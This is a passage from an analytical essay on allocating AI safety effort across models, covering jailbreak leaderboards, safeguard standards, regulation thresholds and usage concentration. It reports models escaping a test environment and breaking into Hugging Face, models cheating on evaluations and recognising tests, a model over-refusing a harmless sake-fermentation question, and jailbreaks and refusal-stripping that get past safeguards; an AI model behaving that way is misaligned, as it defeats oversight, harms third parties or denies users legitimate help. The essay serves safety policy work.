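According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that other developers were already defending against in their products. In Hirshleifer's terms, the best-shot part of the work was done, leaving the weakest-link part.

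FAR.AI therefore published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the leaderboard. It lists common types of jailbreak and requires that no known or easily discovered example reliably produces usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read a model's reasoning, so that one layer can catch what another misses. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems and use it to direct limited testing budgets to the models and domains that need the most scrutiny. The standard resembles Varian's due-care level but carries no penalty for falling short.

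Testing against such a floor is fairly cheap. Based on the averages in the table, random search cost about $3,700 in total for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding staff time and tool development. Reaching the floor takes longer than testing against it. Timm and colleagues say that the strongest safeguards they tested appear to result from more than a year of repeated improvement. A developer that starts now can copy published methods but still has to fit them to its own model.

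A model that passes the test may still be insecure. FAR.AI left out the often more powerful attacks that adapt to a model's responses, and the dollar figures assume an attacker who already has the tools. These figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. The automated grader also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, and nobody tested whether the harmful answers were accurate. The limit on response length differed between models, but even the lowest limit cut off fewer than 0.1% of the responses it applied to.

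Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. An Anthropic spokesperson attributed the company's results to sustained investment in safeguards. In November 2026, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office had got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms.

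More recent tests cover many more models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, and its chemical and biological tests each cover 54 models. For chemical weapons, the rate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. Misusers can raise their chance of success by trying again. If attempts were independent, someone who made twelve would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and about a 16% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on the tracker.

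If a floor counts only refusals, a model could meet it by refusing everything. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a risky biology question and passed it to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones. A floor based on both would be harder to meet through excessive caution.

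### Safety staff outside the leading laboratories

A similar argument applies to where safety specialists work. Many want to join the few laboratories that build the most capable models, on the assumption that safety work there reaches everyone who uses those models. Critics reply that many failures arise only after another organisation has connected a model to its own data, software and customers. A bank might give an AI agent permission to change client records when the agent only needs to read them. The model's developer may never learn of this, so someone at the bank has to understand the risk.

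Older industries divide the work this way. Aircraft manufacturers employ safety engineers, but airlines and maintenance companies also run safety programmes. Cloud companies secure their data centres, and their customers are responsible for the software they run there. In 2011, US banking regulators told banks to have independent, knowledgeable people challenge the mathematical models they used, including models they had bought. The EU's AI Act likewise gives organisations that use high-risk AI systems their own duties, such as human oversight and monitoring.

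The leading laboratories still have the advantage that their staff can examine a model's internal workings and training and see patterns of attack across millions of users. Research on model internals and on protecting the weights from theft benefits from concentration, but checking permissions and handling incidents have to happen where people use the system.

Spreading staff in this way mostly reduces accidental harm, where the total is roughly the sum of the separate harms. It does less about deliberate misuse, because a bank with an excellent safety team can't stop someone from using a different company's chatbot. Safety staff are more useful against misuse at the less careful developers of capable models, and outsiders who find flaws in those models need a way to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe inconsistent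 reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that stop researchers from publishing what they find. Testers who want to cover many models face these obstacles again at each company.

### Models that anyone can alter

Even if an open-weight model meets the standard when it is released, a user can remove its safeguards the next day. Gleave says that FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a start-up that offers a capable open-weight model with many of its safeguards removed. Gleave expects that if all US developers adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. FAR.AI left open-weight models off the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them.

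This is a serious objection to a floor made of refusals and filters, but it has less force against one that limits what a model knows. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less harmful knowledge to recover if someone strips out the refusals. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. Gleave considers this one of the most promising methods for open weights, but says developers are reluctant to experiment with the most expensive stage of training. He estimates that a nonprofit could run such an experiment for about $100,000 on a small model and $2 million on a larger one. Data filtering would be harder to apply to hacking, because writing malicious software requires much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

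A floor for hosted models is also useful while they remain the most capable. Someone who turns to a weaker open-weight model may get worse help, and running a large one privately takes hardware and skill. In Varian's account of attack and defence, an attacker gives up when the effort required is too great for the possible gain. A floor can therefore deter some people even if others can get around it.

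### Models that nobody would choose

A safety team could also waste a lot of work on models that no one serious about misuse would want. If a small model can't explain anything dangerous beyond what a search engine finds, improving its refusals won't prevent an attack. Taken literally, the weakest-link formula implies that the worst of 1.86 million models determines the safety of all of them.

Defenders of the floor reply that it need only cover models that misusers can reach and that are capable enough to help them. FAR.AI's own argument refers only to "reachable, frontier models". The formula becomes

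X = min xᵢ, over every model i that is both reachable and capable.

This makes the task much smaller. The 54 models in Gray Swan's tests are a rough guide to how many separate releases deserve attention. A random search like FAR.AI's would cost about $5,000 per model, or around $270,000 for all 54. Raising the floor means covering dozens of models, which is much closer to concentrating effort than "across many models" implies.

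The list would need regular revision. A model might be capable enough to help with fraud but not with a biological weapon, so the required protection should depend on the type of harm and increase as models improve. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that developers have no agreed way to decide how much to strengthen safeguards as capabilities grow.

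Even if the floor applies only to capable models, it would have to cover some obscure ones. For example, someone might deliberately fine-tune a leading open-weight model to remove its refusals. The resulting model may have only a few hundred users, but it keeps most of the original's ability.

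## The case for protecting the most dangerous models and uses first

People who hold the third position would concentrate safety effort on a few targets, chosen by what a model can do or what people use it for rather than by its popularity. A fine-tune that can help someone carry out a cyberattack may deserve more attention than a shopping assistant with a million users, even if the fine-tune has only a few hundred.

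In the allocation formula, this means giving the most weight to severity, Sᵢ. Suppose a popular chatbot gives 10,000 harmful answers a month, each doing an average of $100 of damage, or $1 million in all. A model that is good at hacking gives only ten harmful answers a month, but one in a hundred leads to an attack that costs $50 million. Its expected damage is $5 million a month, so it should be protected first. But this order depends heavily on the one-in-a-hundred rate, which is a guess. If the rate is one in a thousand, the expected damage drops to $500,000 and the chatbot comes first.

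Download counts are a poor guide to how much harm a model could do, since the most downloaded open-weight models are mostly small components that can do little harm. Capable models can also have few users. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but its first-month downloads from Hugging Face were only a tenth of DeepSeek R1's and less than a twentieth of gpt-oss's.

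A model can do damage before it has any users. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In a post that Axios quoted, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests.

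### How the law picks out dangerous models

The EU AI Act has a special class for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Providers of these models must test them by attacking them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This threshold is a convenient first filter because a developer can calculate the number of operations before anyone has tested the model.

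The European Commission can also designate a model below that line, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Five describe the model: its number of parameters, its training data, its training computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its measured abilities, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The other two describe its reach: the number of registered end users, for which the Act gives no figure, and its impact on the EU market. The Commission must presume that market impact is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access, but it must still weigh the other criteria. It advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that run AI agents. The European test is therefore based mostly on capability, with popularity as a supplement.

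The Act also classes some uses as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, whatever model is behind them. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that a 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for these uses to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model taken off the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Incidents at AI laboratories gave the rules their first enforcement test in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

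The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which became law on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times the EU threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), all these developers must publish a report on each model's intended uses and restrictions. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk, which means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That definition would not cover bad medical advice that harms thousands of people one at a time.

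Computation is only a rough proxy for danger, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, more than twice the EU threshold. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, compared with 126 for the first version of GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. GPT-5 took perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. If that is right, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025 was above the EU threshold and below California's.

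Revenue is a worse proxy. A revenue threshold spares small companies a burden they may not be able to carry, but a small company can build a dangerous model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its Chinese developer, Z.ai, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, about a fifth of California's threshold. The exact threshold matters less than the flexibility to correct for a bad proxy. The Commission can designate a model individually, and it may also change the computation threshold.

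### What government testers choose to examine

Government testers mostly choose models by capability, though they have no fixed formula. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. The institute's main test areas, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, are chemistry and biology, hacking, and autonomy, where a single failure could do a great deal of damage.

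CAISI has examined a series of leading Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek and Moonshot, partly for political reasons. When it published its first DeepSeek evaluation in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". A model's country of origin can matter for security, but it doesn't determine how much harm the model could do, and a testing programme that chose models mainly by origin could miss a dangerous one from a friendly country.

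Moonshot put Kimi K3 on its own servers on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together that month and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few evaluations, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

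A week of narrow testing was enough to place the model between GLM-5.2 and the leaders, but not to find out much about chemistry or biology. A team that has to move on to the next release may never go back to test those areas.

Choosing the most capable models also gives testers the hardest work. Testers have complained of short deadlines and shared connections, and Lawrence Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and recognise when they are being tested. Many leading models also score so highly on routine hacking tests that the results no longer separate them, and harder tests cost more. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to Stan. With so few staff, the Commission has to be selective even among the models that the Act puts in its top class.

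### Spending more on the riskiest tasks

Effort can also follow the task instead of the model. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, an online essay, starts from a common objection to expensive safeguards: a company that pays for them will lose customers to one that doesn't. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* replies that this assumes the company pays the extra cost on every task. If it spends m times the normal amount on a fraction f of its tasks, and the tasks otherwise cost the same, its total cost is multiplied by

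1 + f(m − 1).

Spending 100 times as much on one task in a thousand raises the total cost by about 10%. At one task in a hundred, the upper end of the essay's range, the same safeguards would almost double the total. To keep the increase below 10%, the company could then spend only about ten times the normal amount on each of those tasks.

The extra money could pay for more checks while an agent works, or for a separate agent that developers have vetted more heavily. According to the essay, some of the tasks that deserve this spending are fairly obvious, such as developing a new frontier model or moving a large company's main database. A company can also redesign its work so that the risky part is small, just as firms let only a few trusted employees access the bank account and make everyone else send a request. A high price might also help identify these tasks, because customers would pay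 it mainly for their most important work.

The author concedes that the basic idea is close to common sense, and that it fails if risk is spread across too many tasks to isolate. A commenter objected that developers already run classifiers on every request and put fewer controls on their weaker models. The author replied that those classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous questions, while the essay is about doing legitimate but critical work reliably.

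That answer also shows the proposal's limit, because it depends on the user's cooperation. A bank that fears an accident has good reason to send a risky database change to the agent with stronger safeguards, but someone planning an attack will pick the agent with weaker ones and describe the task as harmless. To prevent misuse, a check that uses little compute has to screen every task. Anthropic's newer classifiers work like this, but they protect only the hosted models behind them. The first check also limits how much protection they provide. If it misses one dangerous task in five, improving the stronger safeguards won't stop those tasks, because the safeguards are never applied to them.

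### Having fewer developers to protect

Another way to concentrate safety effort is to reduce the number of places that need it. In *The Bread and Butter Problem in AI Policy*, Miles Brundage compares safety and security work to butter and AI development to bread. More people are entering safety and security work, but companies, products and capabilities are growing faster, so each project gets less attention. He expects policymakers to be stretched in the same way as they assess risks across a growing number of companies and models. He therefore asks why development shouldn't be consolidated, for instance in an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, or slowed down to give safety staff more time.

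Brundage doesn't think consolidating AI projects is obviously right. Less competition could make AI research less efficient and might hand the lead to authoritarian countries. Legal and political obstacles could block consolidation even if it were a good idea. A merged project might also advance so much faster that its safety staff would be no less stretched than before. He mentions partial versions, such as consolidating only data centre security or requiring companies to share what they learn about safety. AI might also take over some of the security work, which would add capacity for safety and security without reducing the number of projects.

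Partial consolidation looks more promising for the third position. Sharing methods helps every developer of a dangerous model and requires no mergers. Full consolidation would also have to include the developers least likely to join. If 300 safety specialists worked at three American laboratories instead of thirty, each laboratory would have 100 specialists instead of 10, but a Chinese company could still publish the next capable open-weight model.

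### The list of dangerous models keeps growing

Listing the most dangerous models is useful only while there are few of them. Open-weight developers reach each new level of ability some months after the leading laboratories, and anyone can then copy and alter their models.

The newest estimate of the delay, dated 3 December 2026, is from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Raschka took the best open-weight model's score on a combined index and found when a publicly available hosted model had first matched it. The delay was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days, because the delay grows until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

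Other measures give longer delays. Epoch AI found an average delay of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete. For hacking, UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most models released in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

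The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind the leaders, but CAISI, which included tests that are not public, put the gap at about eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, so the shortest estimates probably understate how far open-weight models lag. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Three months is best read as the low end of a range that extends to about eight.

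During that period, a safety team can cover a dangerous capability by working with a few companies. Afterwards, the capability is available in a model that nobody can recall. For example, by July 2026 four publicly released hosted models had completed the simulated network attack, and Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model in the institutes' published results to do so. The price falls too. UK AISI calculated that a long attempt at such an attack cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far.

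For open-weight models, most of the work therefore has to come before release. Z.ai seems to have partly accepted this. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The two weeks achieved little, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI had found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to develop an attack when the task wasn't presented as malicious.

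The open-weight model best at hacking also changed twice that summer, from GLM-5.2 in June to Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. A team that wanted to test each new leader had about a month per model. The older models could still help with an attack, so each new leader added to the number that could.

The team's list may also have to grow, depending on how the team defines danger. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model can drop out of the class as others overtake it, and the class stays small. Under a fixed standard, such as the ability to complete the simulated network attack, no model drops out, so the list grows as more models meet the standard.

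A moving standard makes sense where defences improve at the same time. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Once the software's owners have fixed those flaws, a model that can find them is less dangerous. It is harder to see what the equivalent of those fixes would be in biology. A model that can help someone make a pathogen will probably be just as useful for that a year later, even if fifty better models have come out by then.

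## How concentrated the use of models is

For most kinds of harm, how much a model exposes people to harm depends on how much they use it. A safety team could examine nearly everything people rely on if ten models handled 95% of all use, but not if ten thousand models had equal shares. How concentrated use is depends on whether it is measured by downloads, derivatives, tokens, users or applications. Open-weight models show strong concentration by several of these measures, but the leaders differ from one measure to another.

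### Downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records to count downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Unlike the platform's public counts, its counts include at most one download per user per day. It excludes models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which leaves 851,000 of the platform's 1.88 million models and 97.6% of all downloads. The final data cover 2.2 billion downloads.

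Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models account for 49.6% of downloads. This figure is often misreported. Hugging Face's spring report (2026), for example, attributes that share to the 200 most-downloaded models, or 0.01% of all models. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most-downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and combined the lists. Many models stayed on the list for months, so the 53,000 weekly places went to only 2,875 different models. A team could probably reach half of all downloads with fewer models by picking those with the highest totals, but the paper doesn't show that 200 would be enough.

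A simpler count shows how quickly the benefit of testing one more model falls. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* examined the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The last column below divides each group's share by the number of models in the group.

| Rank by downloads | Share of downloads | Average per model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 24.8% | 2.5% |
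| 11 to 100 | 28.6% | 0.32% |
| 101 to 500 | 25.7% | 0.064% |
| 501 to 3,000 | 20.9% | 0.008% |

A model in the first group adds about 300 times as much coverage as one in the last group. In this snapshot, 100 models accounted for half of the downloads, but the total counts only the top 3,000 models.

Concentration has also changed over time. Longpre and colleagues tracked it partly with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and a market split equally among ten companies scores 0.1. For these trends, they counted only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time, because automated systems keep fetching old models that few people use.

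Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of volunteers began making adapters for it. Concentration fell, most steeply in early 2024, and the share of developers outside the leading group grew from 20% to more than half. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen gained users.

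Even after that rise, no single developer dominated. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the ten leading developers had 53.4% of downloads. Their shares imply an index of roughly 0.05, about the same as if twenty developers had equal shares. The largest, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models. A safety team that started with the largest developer would be working with a group that can distribute a repaired model but depends on someone else to repair it.

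Hugging Face's summer report (August 2026) seems to describe a far more concentrated platform. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes it, 1.5% of the 2.96 million models account for 99.2% of downloads. That is still about 44,000 models, too many for any team to red-team by hand.

The summer figures are not proof that concentration has risen since 2025. In those figures, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. Longpre and colleagues counted 851,000 such models a year earlier. A model's lifetime total cannot fall, and developers are unlikely to have deleted half of the more popular models, so the two analyses probably count downloads differently.

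### Why downloads misstate use

The most-downloaded model of 2026 is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into lists of numbers so that software can compare passages. People and programs downloaded it 1.55 billion times in seven months, according to The AI Wire. That is about 70% of the total that Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years, which shows how much download totals depend on whether repeat downloads are counted.

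Download counts can overstate how much a model is used, because software may download a model without anyone using it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests fetch an old model called OPT-125M. Lambert and Brand (2026) point out in *The ATOM Report* that counts can also understate use, because a company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and run a large service from that copy.

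These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different models, which is one reason downloads are a poor guide to danger. Automated tests mostly use small models, which are cheap to run, while large models are more likely to reach people through a company's servers. According to The AI Wire, models with fewer than a billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads, and models with more than 100 billion have 1%.

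The most-downloaded models also tend to be old. None of the top 25 was published in 2026, and thirteen are dated 2022. Some of these may be older, because Hugging Face began recording creation dates in March 2022 and gave every earlier model the same date, as Laufer and colleagues explain. theCUBE Research suggests that such models keep being downloaded because companies have already built them into their systems.

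Download counts also depend on who does the counting. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared this with Hugging Face's count of 2.045 billion for the year to date. Alibaba included other platforms, according to eWeek's *Alibaba's Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*, which may explain part of the gap. Qwen leads by either count, since Hugging Face's figures for Google and Meta are 418 million and 227 million, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*.

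### Derivatives

Most derivative models seem to come from a small number of base models. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) identified 2,975 models that 3,859 applications on Hugging Face use directly, then followed fine-tuning links from each model to its ancestors and descendants. Of the 109,211 models reached this way, 98,436 (90.1%) trace back to 161 base models.

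That percentage is probably too high for Hugging Face as a whole, because the method over-represents large families. If an application uses one member of a family of 10,000, the search adds the other 9,999 to the sample. A model with no relatives is included only if an application uses it directly.

Laufer and colleagues avoided this problem by examining every public model on the platform. They found 191,072 fine-tuning links between a parent and a child, and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent. The average fine-tune therefore has about 1,250 siblings. If every parent had the same number of fine-tunes, there would be only about 150 parents. The real distribution is uneven, with many parents that have only one or two children, but the calculation supports the general finding of Ma and colleagues without relying on their sample.

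Most families are also shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted 40,922 grandparent-parent-child chains, so only about a fifth of fine-tunes come from another fine-tune. The rest were fine-tuned directly from a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent. A few families are much deeper, and Ma and colleagues found one with 40 generations.

Both analyses rely on developers to record which models they built on, so they miss any links that weren't recorded. Laufer and colleagues also treat different sizes of the same model, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B, as separate families when the developer released each as its own base model. A list of 161 base models may therefore come from far fewer developers. According to *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face, 134,553 derivatives come from 271 models by Qwen, and 38,823 come from 17 models by Black Forest Labs, the developer of FLUX.1-dev.

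Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models and found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. They excluded repackaged copies, derivatives with five or fewer downloads, and image generators such as FLUX.1-dev.

Across all types of model, Qwen's lead is smaller. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer report as counting 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. In *hf derivatives monthly*, Google has more fine-tunes than Qwen (32,433 to 28,908) but fewer adapters (38,865 to 94,320). The difference between adapters and fine-tunes matters for safety work because a user loads an adapter together with the original model and can sometimes keep the adapter when the original changes, while a fine-tune usually contains its own altered copy of the weights.

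### Tokens, users and applications

Most companies that run models don't publish how many tokens each model handles. The main public source is OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models run by many companies. Lambert and Brand obtained its figures for the ten open-weight models with the most tokens each month. In January 2026, DeepSeek's models had 31.1% of the tokens in this group, and a single model from the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%.

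Qwen did not lead in either place, although it had more than twice as many downloads the following month as the next eight developers combined. The likely reason is that Qwen offers many small models, which people can download and run themselves, while DeepSeek's most popular models are so large that most people need a company to run them. DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters.

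Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures because the service has a limited selection of models and users, and attracts people who want models they can't easily get elsewhere. OpenRouter's monthly top ten models may also include none from a developer whose total usage is large but spread over many models.

It is unclear from public data how use divides between open-weight models and closed models, which people can use only as hosted models. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Nagle and Yue that closed models have 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. But in a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter, the investor Tunguz found that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be assigned to either group. Some of the difference may be a real shift toward open models, but Tunguz also says that they still handle only a fraction of all AI use.

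User numbers are even harder to match to particular models. A provider usually announces how many people use its service, which may contain several models. One person can use two of them in a single conversation if the service passes a risky question to a weaker model. Someone who uses two services appears in both totals. Developers of open-weight models often have no way to count users. Hugging Face reported 13 million users in 2025, but these are users of the platform, not customers of companies that run the models it hosts.

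Use looks much more dispersed when measured by which models developers choose to build applications on. Of the 2,975 models that Ma and colleagues found in applications, 2,059 appeared in only one application. The most widely used of those they name, FLUX.1-dev, appeared in 64. But only 2,008 of the 3,859 applications listed their models, and each application counts once however many people use it. The applications were also all shared on Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence about banks, hospitals or other businesses that build on hosted models.

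The leaders by each measure have little in common:

| Measure | Leader | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads within the top 3,000 models, July 2026 | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 9.1% |
| Downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8% |
| New derivatives of leading language models, February 2026 | Qwen family | 69% |
| Tokens within OpenRouter's ten leading open-weight models, January 2026 | DeepSeek family | 31.1% |
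| Hugging Face applications that list their models, 2025 | FLUX.1-dev | 3.2% |

The percentages aren't comparable, because some rows cover single models and others cover whole families. Still, a team that protected the leader on one measure could easily miss the leaders on all the others. The strongest support for concentrating effort comes from the figures on derivatives, if safeguards survive when someone alters a model.

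### How quickly the leaders change

A ranking is useful only if it lasts long enough for a team to act on it. In little more than two years, three families of language models have each led in new derivatives. The share based on models from the French company Mistral peaked at 57% in December 2023, and the share based on Meta's Llama peaked at 44% in August 2024. Qwen's share grew quickly after the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024 and has been at least 40% since May 2025.

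Cumulative downloads showed the change later, with Qwen passing Llama only in September 2025 (325.4 million to 323.7 million). Old downloads stay in the total, so a model family can lose most of its new users and still rank first for months. The number of derivative models or downloads added each month gives earlier warning of a new leader.

Shares of token use can change much faster. On OpenRouter, Llama fell from 37.4% of the leading open-weight models' tokens in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek had 75.6% in June 2025 but less than half that share by January 2026. Xiaomi released its model in December 2025 and had 27.2% by the next month.

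A tester who chose targets once a year would have struggled to keep up with these changes. Suppose the tester picked Llama in January 2025 because it had the most tokens. If Llama's share fell steadily to zero by August, it averaged only about 11% over the year. Choosing Qwen for its derivatives would have worked better, but the tester would still have been late to test new versions. Qwen 3 came out in April 2025, so the tester would not have examined it until January 2026, a month before Qwen 3.5 came out.

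Attention to any one model is also short-lived. Engagement lasts about six weeks on average after a model's release, according to Hugging Face's spring report, which cites *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (2025) by Choksi, Mandel and Benthall. This figure probably reflects discussion more than use, since Laufer and colleagues describe the paper as a study of conversations among community members. Models stay among the most downloaded for longer. In Longpre and colleagues' data, 2,875 models shared 53,000 weekly places in the top 200, so each spent about 18 weeks there on average, though not necessarily in a row.

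Older models stay in use after a new one takes the lead. Llama still had 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, after it had dropped out of OpenRouter's top ten. Last year's test results therefore keep some of their value, and the greater risk is missing new models. An annual plan could name the main base models in advance but keep perhaps a third or half of the budget for models that come out during the year. A plan that measures use by derivatives needs a smaller reserve than one that measures it by tokens. A plan based on total downloads would hardly change from year to year, but it would mostly cover small, old components.

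### What providers and hosts could add

The public data are good enough to find the base models behind most recorded derivatives. A list of 150 to 200 would cover a large part of them, and a small team could keep it up to date. For tokens, users and commercial applications, the figures that would settle the matter are mostly in private hands:

- Providers of hosted models know how many tokens each model handles, and how many of those come through other companies' products.
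- Cloud companies know the same for the open-weight models they serve, including fine-tunes that their customers never publish.
- Hugging Face has download records without daily repeats, which it gave to Longpre and colleagues.
- Application makers know which model answers their customers, and when they last changed it.

Monthly usage totals for each model would be enough to measure how concentrated use is, so companies wouldn't have to reveal anything about individual users. The European Commission has a reason to ask for some of this data, since registered users and market reach are among its criteria for designating a model as posing systemic risk. Nobody has a complete record of the models people run on their own computers, and a survey could give only a rough estimate.

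For deliberate misuse, the most important number is how many requests are harmful. Even perfect token counts would not measure this, and it may have little to do with total traffic. Suppose a popular hosted model receives a billion requests a month and one in 100,000 is harmful, while a derivative without safeguards receives 100,000 requests and one in five is harmful. The hosted model gets 10,000 harmful requests and the derivative gets 20,000, although its traffic is 10,000 times smaller. Providers that monitor their models could publish the first figure, but the second would have to come from whoever runs the derivative, who may not want to measure it.

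## Whether safeguards, flaws and fixes pass from a base model to its derivatives

Most derivatives with a recorded parent come from a small number of base models, so a safeguard in one of those models could protect thousands of others, but only if it survives the changes people later make to the model. Flaws and patches can also pass down, though not necessarily as often as safeguards do.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

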